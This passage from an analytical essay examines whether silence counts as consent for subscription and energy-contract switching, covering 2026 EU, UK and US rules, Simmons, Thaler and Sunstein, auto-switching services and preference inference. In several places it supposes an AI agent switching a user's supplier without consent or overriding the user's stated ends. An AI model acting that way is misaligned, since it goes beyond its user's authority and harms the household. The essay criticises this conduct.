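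On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a stricter rule in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Customers would get a reminder before a free trial ends and would then have to actively accept the paid contract, according to Nordqvist's *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription* (2026). Later renewals could still go through without a response from the customer, after a reminder. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, list AI agents among the subjects on which the act's level of protection still needs to be examined.

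Some countries already require reminders. ECC-Net, a network of European consumer centres, reports that French traders must warn customers between one and three months before a contract renews, and Italian traders at least 30 days before.

### British and American rules in late 2026

Britain is about to require renewal reminders as well. The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) would take effect on 1 January 2027, for new contracts only. According to Subscription Compass' *Subscription renewal reminder rules in the UK*, the trader's main duty for subscriptions that don't begin with a free or discounted period is to send a notice for each renewal payment that falls at the end of a six-month period. A contract that renews for a year or more needs an extra, earlier notice.

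Each notice must state the date, the amount and any increase since the last payment. It must also tell customers that they will owe the money unless they end the contract, as DWF's *Subscription contracts preparing for change in 2026* explains. People who miss the notice can still cancel within 14 days after a trial ends or a long contract renews.

The UK subscription regime excludes utilities, telecoms and financial services, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*. Energy tariffs, landlines and insurance, where regulators found so much inertia, therefore remain under their own rules.

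Mann (2026), in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*, reports that British consumers have around 155 million subscriptions, and Bristows' *UK government confirms new subscription contracts rules for Spring 2027* reports that almost 10 million are unwanted. If those government estimates are right, a company that assumed a silent customer wanted to continue would be correct about 94% of the time, which is why silence is such a tempting signal. The unwanted subscriptions cost people about £1.6 billion a year.

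In the United States, regulators use the term *negative option* for an arrangement in which the seller treats the customer's silence as acceptance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a broad "click to cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* explains that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis required by law. The decision revived the original 1973 rule, which covers product-of-the-month clubs, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking Seeks Comments by April 13 2026*. These clubs send members goods and bill them unless they refuse in time.

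The FTC started over in March 2026 by asking for comments on a possible new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* quotes the agency's head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, defending part of the practice as "lowering transaction costs and ensuring consumers receive uninterrupted service".

American online customers still have some protection. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires sellers to get express informed consent before charging for a negative option and to offer a simple way to stop the charges. The act remains fully in force (Cooley, *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing*, 2026). State and city rules go further. Connecticut has new protections against automatic renewal (Lockhart, *'Click to cancel' rule now protects CT consumers from auto-renewal*, 2026), and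 New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October (TechSpot, *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect*, 2026).

These rules let contracts renew and are meant to ensure that customers know about this and can cancel. None of them treats silence as proof that customers want to continue. An agent proposing a new supplier has less reason to treat silence as consent than a company renewing an old contract, because the agent's user has never agreed to that supplier.

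### When silence can be consent

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), a book about whether citizens consent to their government merely by living under it, the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence can be genuine consent. Suppose the chair of a company board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. The members have agreed to Tuesday, and anyone who misses the meeting can't claim they weren't consulted.

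Simmons argues that this works only under certain conditions, which are roughly these:

- The person knows what is going on and that this is an occasion for agreeing or objecting.
- They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it.
- They know when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting will not have extremely bad consequences for them.

The first three conditions ensure that the silence doesn't come from ignorance or misunderstanding, and the last two ensure that it is voluntary. If the chair had asked board members to object by cutting off an arm, their silence would not have been consent.

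Simmons also distinguishes consent from approval. A citizen may approve of a government without having agreed to obey it, and some behaviour shows only that a person would probably agree if asked. If a household stays with the same electricity supplier for five years and nobody asks whether it wants to, its silence isn't consent. At best, staying shows that the household would probably have agreed.

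The GDPR is stricter than Simmons, because under it silence isn't consent even when the person understood everything. One reason to be stricter online is that a website's operator can't tell whether a user has read the text beside a box, and so can't tell whether Simmons's first condition holds. The chair, by contrast, can see that the board members are awake and listening.

### "We will switch you on Friday unless you reply"

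Suppose an agent emails this message on Monday, naming the new supplier and a saving of £50 a year. Objecting is easy, since one word will do, and it has no terrible consequences, because the user keeps the present tariff. If the agent said that users who refuse would lose its help with all their other bills, it would be less clear that objecting has no terrible consequences.

The time allowed is a bigger problem. Four days may be enough for someone who checks email daily, but not for someone in hospital or on holiday. The deadline is also vague, because "on Friday" could mean first thing in the morning or midnight.

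The first condition is the most likely to fail, because the user may never have opened the email or may have thought it was a scam.

Silence can be decent evidence of what people want without being consent, as these invented figures show. Suppose 60 of 100 users read the message and 12 of those reply to object. The other 88 are silent, including 40 who never saw it. If those 40 are like the readers, one in five, or 8 people, would have objected. An agent that switches all 88 will go against the wishes of only 9% of them, but the 40 who never saw the message, 45% of the group, will not have agreed to anything.

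Even the 9% is optimistic, because it assumes that every reader who minds replies. If only half do, the agent still receives 12 objections, but 24 readers minded. Then 12 silent readers and 16 of the people who never saw the message would rather have stayed, which is 32% of those the agent switches.

The agent could improve the message by allowing three weeks, giving an exact deadline, sending it by text as well as email, and checking that the user has opened it. But once the agent knows it has the user's attention, it can usually ask for a yes or a no. So most of the notices that come closest to meeting Simmons's conditions could have been questions instead.

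There are exceptions, such as car insurance that runs out tonight. If the user doesn't answer a warning, an agent may well be right to renew the policy, but the justification is the harm this prevents, and the agent shouldn't record the silence as consent.

Waiting for a yes can be expensive for people who don't answer, such as the customers who ignored Ofgem's letters. But if an agent switches users who have neither answered nor given permission in advance, it can't appeal to consent. It has to argue that it may act for their own good, which is paternalism.

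### Steering people by their own lights

The best-known defence of mild paternalism is *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They argue that employers, governments and companies may steer people towards choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves", provided opting out is easy and cheap. They call this *libertarian paternalism*. Automatic enrolment in a pension is a standard example.

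Their argument is partly that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish at the front of the counter, and people will take more of whatever is there. An employer has to decide whether to enrol new staff who don't return the pension form. If every arrangement influences people, the planner may as well pick one that helps them.

This argument is less persuasive for an agent considering whether to switch a household's supplier. The household already has electricity, and the agent can leave the current contract in place while it asks. Waiting isn't neutral, since the household may be overpaying, but the agent isn't forced to choose for someone who has no contract yet.

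The other part of the defence is that people can easily opt out, but this protects only those who notice. Most Medicare patients who were randomly assigned to a drug plan kept it even when it was a bad match, although they were free to leave. If an agent made a similar mistake, an "undo" button might help very few of its users.

The ability to opt out protects people better when they can see what a default costs them, as with the pension default that took 12% of employees' pay. Users would probably complain quickly if a switch doubled their monthly bill, but if it removed a repair guarantee, they might not notice until the boiler broke.

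### Is there a true preference to find?

Thaler and Sunstein's standard assumes that people have their own judgments, which the planner can follow. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this assumption is often unfounded. Economists who want to help people by those people's own standards tend to picture a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that makes mistakes. On this view, an analyst who could remove the mistakes would find the person's true preferences.

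Infante and colleagues find no psychological evidence that such an inner agent exists. They imagine a person with unlimited attention, self-control and reasoning ability choosing between cake and fruit. This person might still want the cake more when it is at the front of the counter. Wanting cake because it looks tempting is not an error of logic, so better reasoning may not remove the effect. Better reasoning also can't show which placement of the cake reveals what the person really wants.

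A household might feel comfortable with whichever supplier it has, yet have no settled preference between suppliers when it imagines starting afresh. Goldin and Reck treat the preferences of people who follow the default as unknown, but on Sugden's view some of these people may have no settled preference at all.

Sunstein replied in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018) that people often have clear preferences before anyone steers them, as a driver using satellite navigation has a destination. He accepts that in other cases the steering helps to form their preferences, and they might then approve of more than one outcome. The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent.

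That seems right for simple mistakes. A household that stays because it wrongly believes there is a £100 exit fee is mistaken, even if its other preferences are inconsistent. But the reply helps much less when the agent's only evidence is inaction, because the agent doesn't know whether there is a mistake to correct. If the household has no view, it prefers neither supplier, and the agent can't claim to be following its wishes by choosing one.

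Sugden would rather give people more opportunities and let them decide, an approach *The Community of Advantage* (2018) sets out at length. An agent following this approach would find good offers and make them easy to accept, but that would not help people who never look at the offers.

### What a planner would have to know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a different objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). Even if true preferences exist, a planner who wants to correct people's biases needs to know what those preferences are, how large each bias is, how biases interact, how people differ, what people already do to control themselves, and whether help will make them stop doing it.

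Interacting biases are particularly dangerous to correct one at a time, because they can cancel out. Suppose switching would save a household £50 but cause £60 worth of trouble, so it should stay. The household overestimates both, putting the saving at £100 and the trouble at £110, and correctly stays. If an agent corrects only the household's estimate of the trouble, the household will compare a £100 saving with £60 of trouble, switch, and end up £10 worse off.

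An agent can also miss the ways people already manage their own affairs. Someone who ignores every energy offer from January to September may be waiting to review all their bills in October, as they do each year. An agent could mistake those nine months of silence for neglect. If it then takes over choosing the energy deal, the user may give up the October review altogether, including for bills the agent doesn't handle.

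Defenders of nudging can reply that employers and regulators who set defaults cannot avoid this problem, because a default affects people even when it is chosen in ignorance. The knowledge they need is also sometimes available, as it was in the pharmacy records of Medicare patients.

An agent working for one user has an advantage over a government planner, because it doesn't need a policy that suits millions of different people. It may know the user's bills, habits and past complaints, and it can ask the user what they want. Rizzo and Whitman's objection is therefore strongest against an agent that doesn't ask and, when it lacks information, assumes the user wants what most customers want.

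### Correcting means and replacing ends

In *Why Nudge?* (2014), Sunstein distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. Satellite navigation is an example of the first, because it suggests a better route to a destination the driver has chosen. A planner concerned with ends would send the driver somewhere else because it was a better place to go.

If a household has told its agent that it wants the same electricity for less money, finding a cheaper tariff or telling the household that there is no exit fee affects only the means to that end. But if the household wants to pay extra for a supplier that answers the phone, and the agent switches it to a cheaper one anyway, judging that saving £50 matters more, the agent has replaced the household's end with its own.

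If an agent describes a user's end vaguely, as "a good life" or "what is best for the household", almost any interference looks like a better means to it. The agent therefore has to describe ends as specifically as the user would. A person who wants "cheap electricity without having to ring anyone" has two ends, and a cheap tariff with a call centre open two hours a day satisfies only the first.

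In some cases, an agent can't tell from price data whether inertia is a mistake or a preference. A household that dreads regretting a bad switch may be wrong about how it will feel, or it may simply care about avoiding regret. A person who doesn't want to think about energy at all may have decided that their attention is worth more than the saving.

An agent can check whether accurate information would change the user's mind. Some users who thought there was an exit fee will want to switch once they learn there isn't one, and the agent will have corrected their mistake about means. Others will read the same message, see the £50 saving and still want to stay. If the agent switches them anyway, it can't justify the switch as correcting their mistake about the fee.

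## Switching on a standing instruction: from auto-switching services to AI agents

A user can give an agent a *standing instruction*, which is permission, once and in advance, for a certain kind of change. The agent then doesn't have to ask about every switch or rely on silence. From 2016, several British companies switched households' energy suppliers on this basis. Customers agreed to this when they signed up. The companies then told them before each switch, and customers who were content did nothing.

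### What customers agreed to

Flipper launched in 2016 and had about 30,000 customers by 2020. Look After My Bills, the largest auto-switching service, had around 200,000, according to *Is energy auto-switching right for you?*, an article for the consumer organisation Which? (Ingrams, 2020).

Look After My Bills' *Frequently asked questions* describes how its switching service works. The customer gives the company details of their home, tariff and bank account. If the company finds a saving, it arranges the switch and passes the bank details to the new supplier. It searches again about 49 days before each fixed deal ends, because suppliers are not allowed to charge exit fees after that point. Before every switch, it emails the customer the new supplier's name, the prices and the expected payments. The customer has 14 days from the start of the switch to cancel.

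Switchcraft, a rival, gives customers more time to stop a switch, about four weeks in total. In *We've helped people save millions on their bills*, the company promises to email them 14 days before a switch begins, then to email and text them when it does. They can refuse by replying to the email, and they also have the 14-day cooling-off period.

The services recorded different preferences and made money in different ways. The table is based on Ingrams, except that the preferences listed for Flipper come from the comparison site Selectra and those for Look After My Bills come from its own website.

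| Service | Source of income | What customers could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Flipper | £30 a year from customers, after the first switch | Suppliers and tariffs to avoid |
| Look After My Bills | Commission from suppliers | Renewable electricity only |
| Switchcraft | Commission from suppliers | Tariff type, paper bills, green tariffs, large suppliers only |
| Switchd | £1.99 to £4.99 a month, or commission on its free version | Green tariffs, minimum saving |
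| Weflip | Commission, through its owner GoCompare | The first deal, as a guide to later ones |

Look After My Bills receives the same commission from every supplier it uses, so it has no financial reason to prefer one over another. But it won't move anyone to a supplier that pays it nothing. Commission also gives a service a reason to switch people more often than they would like. Flipper's annual fee avoided both problems, but customers had to pay it.

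Which? tested three of the commission-funded services in December 2019 by getting quotes for three imaginary households. Ingrams reports that at least 18 cheaper tariffs were available elsewhere for one household and at least 22 for another. In the worst case, a service recommended a tariff that cost £216 a year more than the cheapest on the market. The services left out some suppliers because of poor customer service, which may explain part of the gap. However, one service recommended a supplier with known service problems.

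Someone who would otherwise have searched the market should compare the recommended deal with the cheapest one, but someone who would have done nothing should compare it with the default tariff, and could gain a lot from a deal that was only fairly good. Few such people can have been using these services, though. In a survey for Which? in September 2019, only 2% of people who had switched supplier had used an auto-switching service. People had to choose to sign up, and Look After My Bills required internet access and, for most customers, payment by direct debit. These requirements excluded some of the people most likely to be on expensive tariffs.

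### A saving compared with what?

Most services switched a customer only if the saving was at least £50 a year. Look After My Bills and Switchcraft calculate that saving against what the household would pay if it did nothing, including on the default tariff it would move to when its fixed deal ended.

Suppose a household pays £900 a year on a fixed deal with 10 days left. The default tariff costs £1,200 a year, and the best new deal costs £1,100. Over the next 365 days, doing nothing would cost about £1,192, for 10 days at the current price and 355 at the default price. Switching now would therefore save about £92, even though the new deal costs £200 a year more than the current one.

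This is the right comparison because the old price will soon end whether or not the household switches. Switchcraft warns customers that their bills may rise even after a switch that saves them money. But a customer who agreed to "switch me when I can save" may have expected a lower bill, and could reasonably feel misled by a higher one.

### When the cheap suppliers failed

In 2021 wholesale energy prices rose sharply, and many small suppliers could no longer cover their costs. Citizens Advice's *Back from the Brink* counts 28 failures from the start of August that year, affecting over 4 million customers. The regulator's rescue process worked well for most customers, but some waited months for refunds, received inaccurate bills or dealt with aggressive debt collectors.

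The crisis hit auto-switching customers especially hard. Flipper announced its closure in September 2021, and Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading* reports that supplier failures had already affected 18,000 of its customers. If Flipper still had about 30,000 customers, that was three in five, compared with roughly one in seven British households, or 4 million customers, in the whole crisis. We would expect this difference because the service looked for low prices, and the cheapest suppliers were often the weakest. Switchcraft lists Tonik, Green and Orbit among the suppliers it has worked with, and all three failed.

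One of these customers, a writer for the personal finance website loveMONEY, described the experience in *Energy bills* (2021). Weflip first moved the writer to Zebra Energy, saving almost £90, and a year later to Tonik, for a promised saving of £127. Tonik failed within a few months. Another switching service then suggested Green, to save £67 a year. Green failed about five months after the switch, which would have saved only about £28 by then.

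The writer was willing to use smaller suppliers, but only ones with familiar names, and would have avoided Tonik and Green on a comparison website. Both services announced the switches, and the writer let them go ahead, knowing which suppliers they had chosen. Unfamiliar names seemed less worrying when a service had recommended them. People may check a recommendation less carefully than a deal they have found themselves, so an agent should not treat acceptance of its own suggestion as strong evidence of the user's taste.

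The crisis also reversed the usual advice about default tariffs. The price cap kept those tariffs down while new fixed deals reflected higher wholesale prices, so households that had never looked at their tariff were now on one of the best available. By late November 2021, MoneySavingExpert was telling readers that they could not save money by switching.

An instruction such as "never leave me on a default tariff" would have moved people to more expensive deals. A minimum-saving rule prevented this, because no deal met it. Money to the Masses' *Look After My Bills Review* reports that the service paused switching because of a lack of deals. The £50 rule did not account for the risk of a supplier failing, so it could not protect people who had already moved to one that was about to fail.

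### Public rules that move people who gave no instruction

Ofgem's *How you’re protected when energy firms collapse* explains that when an energy supplier fails, Ofgem chooses a new one and moves the customers to it automatically. The price cap limits what they pay there. Households need a supplier immediately, so Ofgem can't wait for millions of replies. The move reveals nothing about what the customers want. Uswitch's *Nearly six million households stuck with supplier they didn't choose* reports that over 70% of customers said they would switch if they could find something cheaper, and 16% for better service. Many customers stayed with the rescuing supplier in 2022 because they couldn't find a cheaper one.

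An American rule moved people out of health plans that were still available. The Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges label plans by the share of medical costs they cover, and silver plans cover more than bronze. People on lower incomes can get *cost-sharing reductions*, which lower their deductibles and other charges, but generally only if they choose a silver plan. Someone who qualifies but picks bronze gives up this help, perhaps without knowing it exists.

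In April 2023 CMS, which runs the federal exchange as well as Medicare, adopted a policy for such people in a rule it presented as simplifying choice (CMS, 2023). From the 2024 plan year, an exchange could renew them into a silver plan if they did not choose a plan themselves. The silver plan had to be the same insurance product with the same network of doctors, and its premium could be no higher than the bronze plan's (National Law Review). According to Georgetown CHIR's *Final 2024 Payment Rule, Part 1*, the wider aim was to encourage lower-income people to enrol in plans with reduced cost-sharing.

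Suppose a woman pays nothing each month for a bronze plan with a $7,000 deductible. A silver plan with the same doctors would also cost her nothing each month and have a $500 deductible. The matching premium and doctors rule out most reasons for preferring bronze, including the attachment to doctors that Drake and colleagues measured in California. Her bronze plan resembles the dominated plans in Handel's study, where people who stayed almost certainly didn't do so out of preference.

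She might still have reasons to want bronze. She may be using it with a tax-free health savings account, which the law allows only with certain plans. Switching to silver could also increase her tax bill. The government subsidises premiums in advance using a forecast of her income, and a silver plan with a higher full price may come with a larger subsidy. If she earns more than forecast, she may then have more to repay. A rule that checks only the monthly premium will not account for either possibility.

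Another objection is that moving people without asking can damage their trust in the exchange. Some insurance brokers had been moving people without authority. Georgetown CHIR's *Final 2026 Notice of Benefit & Payment Parameters* reports that people ended up in plans they had not signed up for, some with higher cost-sharing, and risked unexpected tax bills. CMS responded partly by checking consent when a new broker appeared on an account. The silver policy had much better safeguards, but a member who opened a letter about a plan she had never chosen might not have been able to tell the policy's switch from a broker's unauthorized one.

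CMS repealed the policy in June 2025 as part of a rule that it said was meant to protect people from improper enrolments and changes to their cover (CMS, 2025). A federal court then suspended several parts of that rule, but not this one, and the repeal took effect for 2026 (CMS, *Impacts of City of Columbus v. Kennedy on Open Enrollment (OE) 2026*, 2025). State-run exchanges may still be able to make such moves with federal approval, according to Families USA's *Marketplace Final Rule Sets Major Hurdles to Coverage*. Florida Health Justice Project's *Timeline of Marketplace Changes* (2025) limits the federal repeal to the 2026 plan year, while CMS and Families USA give only a starting date.

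One of the suspended parts would have charged $5 to people whose plans renewed automatically at no cost to them. Unlike the silver policy, which tried to give passive members something better, the charge would have made doing nothing slightly worse, which might have prompted some of them to choose. The Medicare drug plan evidence suggests that most passive members would have paid the charge without making a choice.

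Victoria, in Australia, has rules for moving energy customers who are struggling with their bills to their own retailer's best offer. Customers stay with a company they may be loyal to and avoid the risk of a botched transfer, though the move can't get them a better price from a competitor. The case for acting without an instruction is strong here, since someone behind with their bills is unlikely to be paying extra by choice. But the cheapest offer may come with conditions, such as online billing, that some customers can't manage.

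The American and Victorian policies both allow changes only to things the planner can check. A standing instruction can allow more, because a user can agree to a new supplier or a different network of doctors.

### AI agents in 2026

The older services followed fixed rules and offered a short list of preferences. An AI agent can take instructions in ordinary language, so a user can ask for something not on the list, such as "leave the broadband alone while my daughter has exams". The agent must also work out what the user meant and when to check with them.

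In March, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) described agents that could monitor contracts continuously and act on what they found. Its example is a service that manages a consumer's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. The agent looks for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband, flags unused subscriptions, and carries out approved actions such as switching provider or cancelling a subscription. It alerts the user before any decision that is irreversible or has a large effect.

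The CMA's list of risks includes switches that don't reflect the user's preferences, searches that cover only part of the market, and recommendations biased by hidden incentives. British auto-switching services had already run into versions of all three. Among the safeguards, the CMA suggests:

- compulsory confirmation for high-risk actions
- disclosure of the agent's limitations and commercial ties
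- records that allow someone to check what the agent did
- clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions.

The example leaves open whether changing energy supplier is a high-risk action. If it is, the agent needs the user's approval for each switch, and the standing instruction only lets it search. If it isn't, one approval at sign-up may cover years of switches. An alert is also weaker than a confirmation, because the switch will happen even if the user misses the alert.

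The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the guidance's example of a deal-comparison agent, the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers.

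In March the CMA found that consumer agents mostly had narrow powers. Early shopping agents could search, compare and start simple actions, which the user had to confirm. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that by November large technology companies had launched or were about to launch more general personal agents in Britain, such as Meta's Muse. The auto-switching service is still the clearest model for changing household contracts without new approval for each switch. The customer approves the arrangement at the start and can veto each switch.

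On 30 October four British regulators (the CMA, the FCA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator) issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what each regulator is doing. The regulators followed it with a letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

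Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA also wants insurers and banks to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents the customer has given and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator thinks agents need clear limits.

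These checks matter because a permission is useless if the other company won't accept it. In 2019, three energy suppliers stopped hundreds of switches because Flipper or Switchd had started them, according to a Sunday Times investigation quoted by the blog Green Barrel. A supplier may have good reason to ask whether a customer approved a switch, but it also loses money when customers leave, so it has a reason to make approval hard to prove.

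In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for organisations that will deal with agents, Loosemore (2026) proposes a permission that states what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The company would check who runs the agent and whether the permission is still valid and covers the exact action. It would ask the customer again before doing anything unusual or irreversible, and send them a receipt. Some agents will work through the customer's browser and look just like the customer, so Loosemore also wants limits on the action itself, whoever seems to be taking it.

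US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that he also wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must by law put their clients' interests first. That duty would address agents that favour whoever pays them, but an agent acting in its user's interests would still need information about what the user wants.

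### What to put in the instruction

A household might give its agent an instruction like this:

> You may move my gas and electricity to a fixed deal of up to 12 months if it saves me at least £80 a year compared with doing nothing, after exit fees. Don't use a supplier without a phone line. Text and email me 14 days before you switch. Ask me first if you can't find a good record of the supplier's finances and service. If I move house, or after a year, stop switching and ask me.

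The *scope* is gas and electricity, so the agent has no authority over the broadband, even if it could save a lot there. A vague scope such as "keep my bills down" would let it cancel the boiler cover. The scope should also include which features of a contract may change. This household has allowed a new supplier and a new price, but has ruled out any supplier it can't phone.

The *minimum gain* should cover more than the effort of switching. Let *c* be the cost of the trouble that remains for the user, *q* the chance that the switch goes wrong and *L* the loss if it does. The agent should switch only if

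expected saving > *c* + *q* × *L*

Suppose a household values the remaining trouble of switching at £10, and a supplier's failure would cost it £200 in extra charges and time. In a market where one switch in ten ends in such a failure, an agent should switch only if the saving is more than £30. Where three in ten do, the saving should be more than £70. A fixed minimum of £50 would therefore be cautious enough in the first market but too low in the second. The agent could estimate *q*, the probability of failure, separately for each supplier, but the estimate will be least reliable for new companies, which often have the lowest prices.

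The saving also depends on forecasts. January's rise in the price cap will raise a typical household's yearly bill from about £1,723 to £2,166. A fixed deal at £1,900 is £177 more expensive than today's rate but £266 cheaper than January's. The cap may change again in April, before the deal has run for four months. An agent should tell the user which default price it has assumed and show how the saving would change if that price fell.

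A list of *protected suppliers* can name companies the household won't join, as Flipper's exclusions did, or companies it doesn't want to leave. The second kind is harder to collect on a form, because people may not know how attached they are to a supplier until they see a particular offer. The agent could ask at the start whether the household would leave its present supplier to save £100 a year if the new one's service were equally good. A yes would remove much of the uncertainty left by five years of inaction. If the answer is no, the agent should look for a cheaper tariff with the same company.

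*Notice* gives the user a chance to catch a mistake in the instruction or in the agent's reading of it. Notice may be enough when a switch clearly falls within the instruction, because the user has already agreed to changes of that kind. If a switch falls outside the instruction, or might, the agent has to ask first.

A 14-day cooling-off period does not guarantee full *reversal*, because a problem with a new supplier may show up only on the first bill, or five months later when the company fails. After that period, a household that left a default tariff can usually get a similar one elsewhere, but a household that left an old fixed deal may never get that price again. Look After My Bills also tells customers that cancelling its service doesn't cancel the energy deal it has arranged. The agent should therefore require a higher minimum gain before leaving a contract that the user could not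 get back.

### How permission goes stale

Even a clear instruction can become outdated when a household's circumstances change. Look After My Bills asks new customers whether they receive the Warm Home Discount, a reduction in energy bills for some people on low incomes, because not every supplier it uses offers the discount. Someone who truthfully answers no at 64 may qualify at 67. If nobody updates the answer, the service could move them to a supplier that doesn't offer the discount, and they could save £60 on the tariff but lose more than that by missing the discount.

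A wrong answer at the start has a similar effect. Look After My Bills warns customers not to tick "I don't know" when it asks about their current tariff, because it will then assume they are on a standard one and may switch them while an exit fee applies. Many people in Ofgem's survey were wrong about their tariff type, so a service shouldn't rely on customers to know it. An agent with permission to read the bill can check the tariff itself.

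The market can change even when a household's circumstances don't. A customer who asked in 2018 for the cheapest available deal may have thought a supplier was unlikely to fail. Following the same instruction in September 2021 was much riskier, and the customer had not agreed to that risk. An instruction should therefore record the user's reasons as well as the rule. An agent that knows a user wants "low bills without any trouble" has grounds to stop and ask when suppliers start failing, even if a deal still meets the £50 minimum.

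The service itself may change too. When Weflip's customers were due to move to Look After My Bills, the new company's *Frequently Asked Questions* told them to click one button to agree or another to cancel their auto-switching. This was sensible because they had given their permission to a different company, which chose deals differently. A software update that changes how an AI agent compares suppliers may matter just as much to the user, even though the agent's name stays the same.

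An *expiry date* limits all these problems, but if the agent stops work after a year, the household may end up back on the default tariff it wanted to avoid. The people most likely to miss the renewal request are probably also those who most needed help. In the Medicare records, even people who had once chosen a plan usually did nothing when their next chance came.

Expiry should remove only the agent's power to switch. The agent could still check prices and ask the user whether to switch, giving the likely cost of doing nothing in each message. Events such as a house move, a change in benefits, a wave of supplier failures or a new owner of the service should bring the expiry forward. If the user still doesn't answer, the contract stays as it is. That would have cost many households £200 or more a year in 2015, but in late 2021 it would have kept them on the cheapest tariff they could get.

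## What an AI agent can infer from inaction, and when it should act

When a user has given no standing instruction, or has let one expire, an agent often has little evidence of what the user wants beyond a record of what they have and haven't done. Since about 2000, computer scientists have studied how a program can work out people's goals from their behaviour, a task called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives each outcome a score, or *reward*, and the program learns behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse task, the program starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it.

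### Wanting one thing and doing another

Many of these methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. They make the chance of choosing an option proportional to

e^(*α* × value of the option)

where a higher *α* means fewer slips. Suppose switching supplier is worth £50 a year to a household, staying is worth nothing, and *α* is 0.02 per pound. The household should then switch with a probability of 73% each year, and the chance of its staying five years in a row is about 1 in 700. A program that relies on this formula will conclude that the household likes its supplier enough to outweigh the £50. The formula leaves no room for a household that never looked.

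*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. The researchers therefore modelled people who put things off and can hold false beliefs. Their model multiplies the value of anything *d* periods away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a higher *k* means more impatience.

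A household with a *k* of 1 per month might be deciding whether to switch. Filling in the forms feels like losing £50, and a saving of £80 arrives a month later. Switching today is worth −50 + 80/2 = −£10, so the household waits. Switching next month looks worth −50/2 + 80/3, or about £1.70, so the household plans to switch then. But when next month comes, switching immediately is again worth −£10, so the household can keep putting it off for five years while still intending to switch.

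In the researchers' own example, Alice heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and eats at the doughnut shop instead. In one test, a simulated person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, but the model still gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, because temptation could account for the doughnuts. A version of the model without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. The 120 people whom Evans and colleagues asked to explain such walks also favoured explanations about temptation.

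Alice's route shows what she intended, because she set off towards the café. A household that does nothing usually leaves no such evidence, though an agent may sometimes find some. For example, a user who has opened a comparison website three times and abandoned the form each time looks much more like Alice than like a contented customer.

### Why more data cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot tell a person's preferences from their mistakes by behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person turns those wants into actions, including any biases. The observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same actions.

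| What the household wants | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To keep its supplier | Always picks what it wants most | Stays |
| To leave its supplier | Always picks what it wants least | Stays |
| Nothing in particular | Does nothing, whatever it wants | Stays |

The second row is absurd, but it fits the record perfectly. More records wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. For any reward the observer proposes, some planner produces the observed behaviour from it.

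Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help either. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the first two rows, hardly lengthens the description. They also argue, without a full proof, that the account most people would find reasonable is more complicated than any of the three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

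We reject the second row because of what we believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions* and think people share many of them, which is why we can often guess what a neighbour wants. Economists rely on them too. Goldin and Reck assumed that someone who opts out of a default wants the option they picked. Handel's dominated plans are convincing evidence of friction because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same doctors and treatments.

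For a household and its electricity supplier, the first and third rows are both believable, and common sense isn't enough to decide between them. In court, BT argued for something like the first and Le Patourel for something like the third. An agent that counts long silence as loyalty assumes an answer to that dispute, even if its designers never considered the question.

### A vase and an electricity contract

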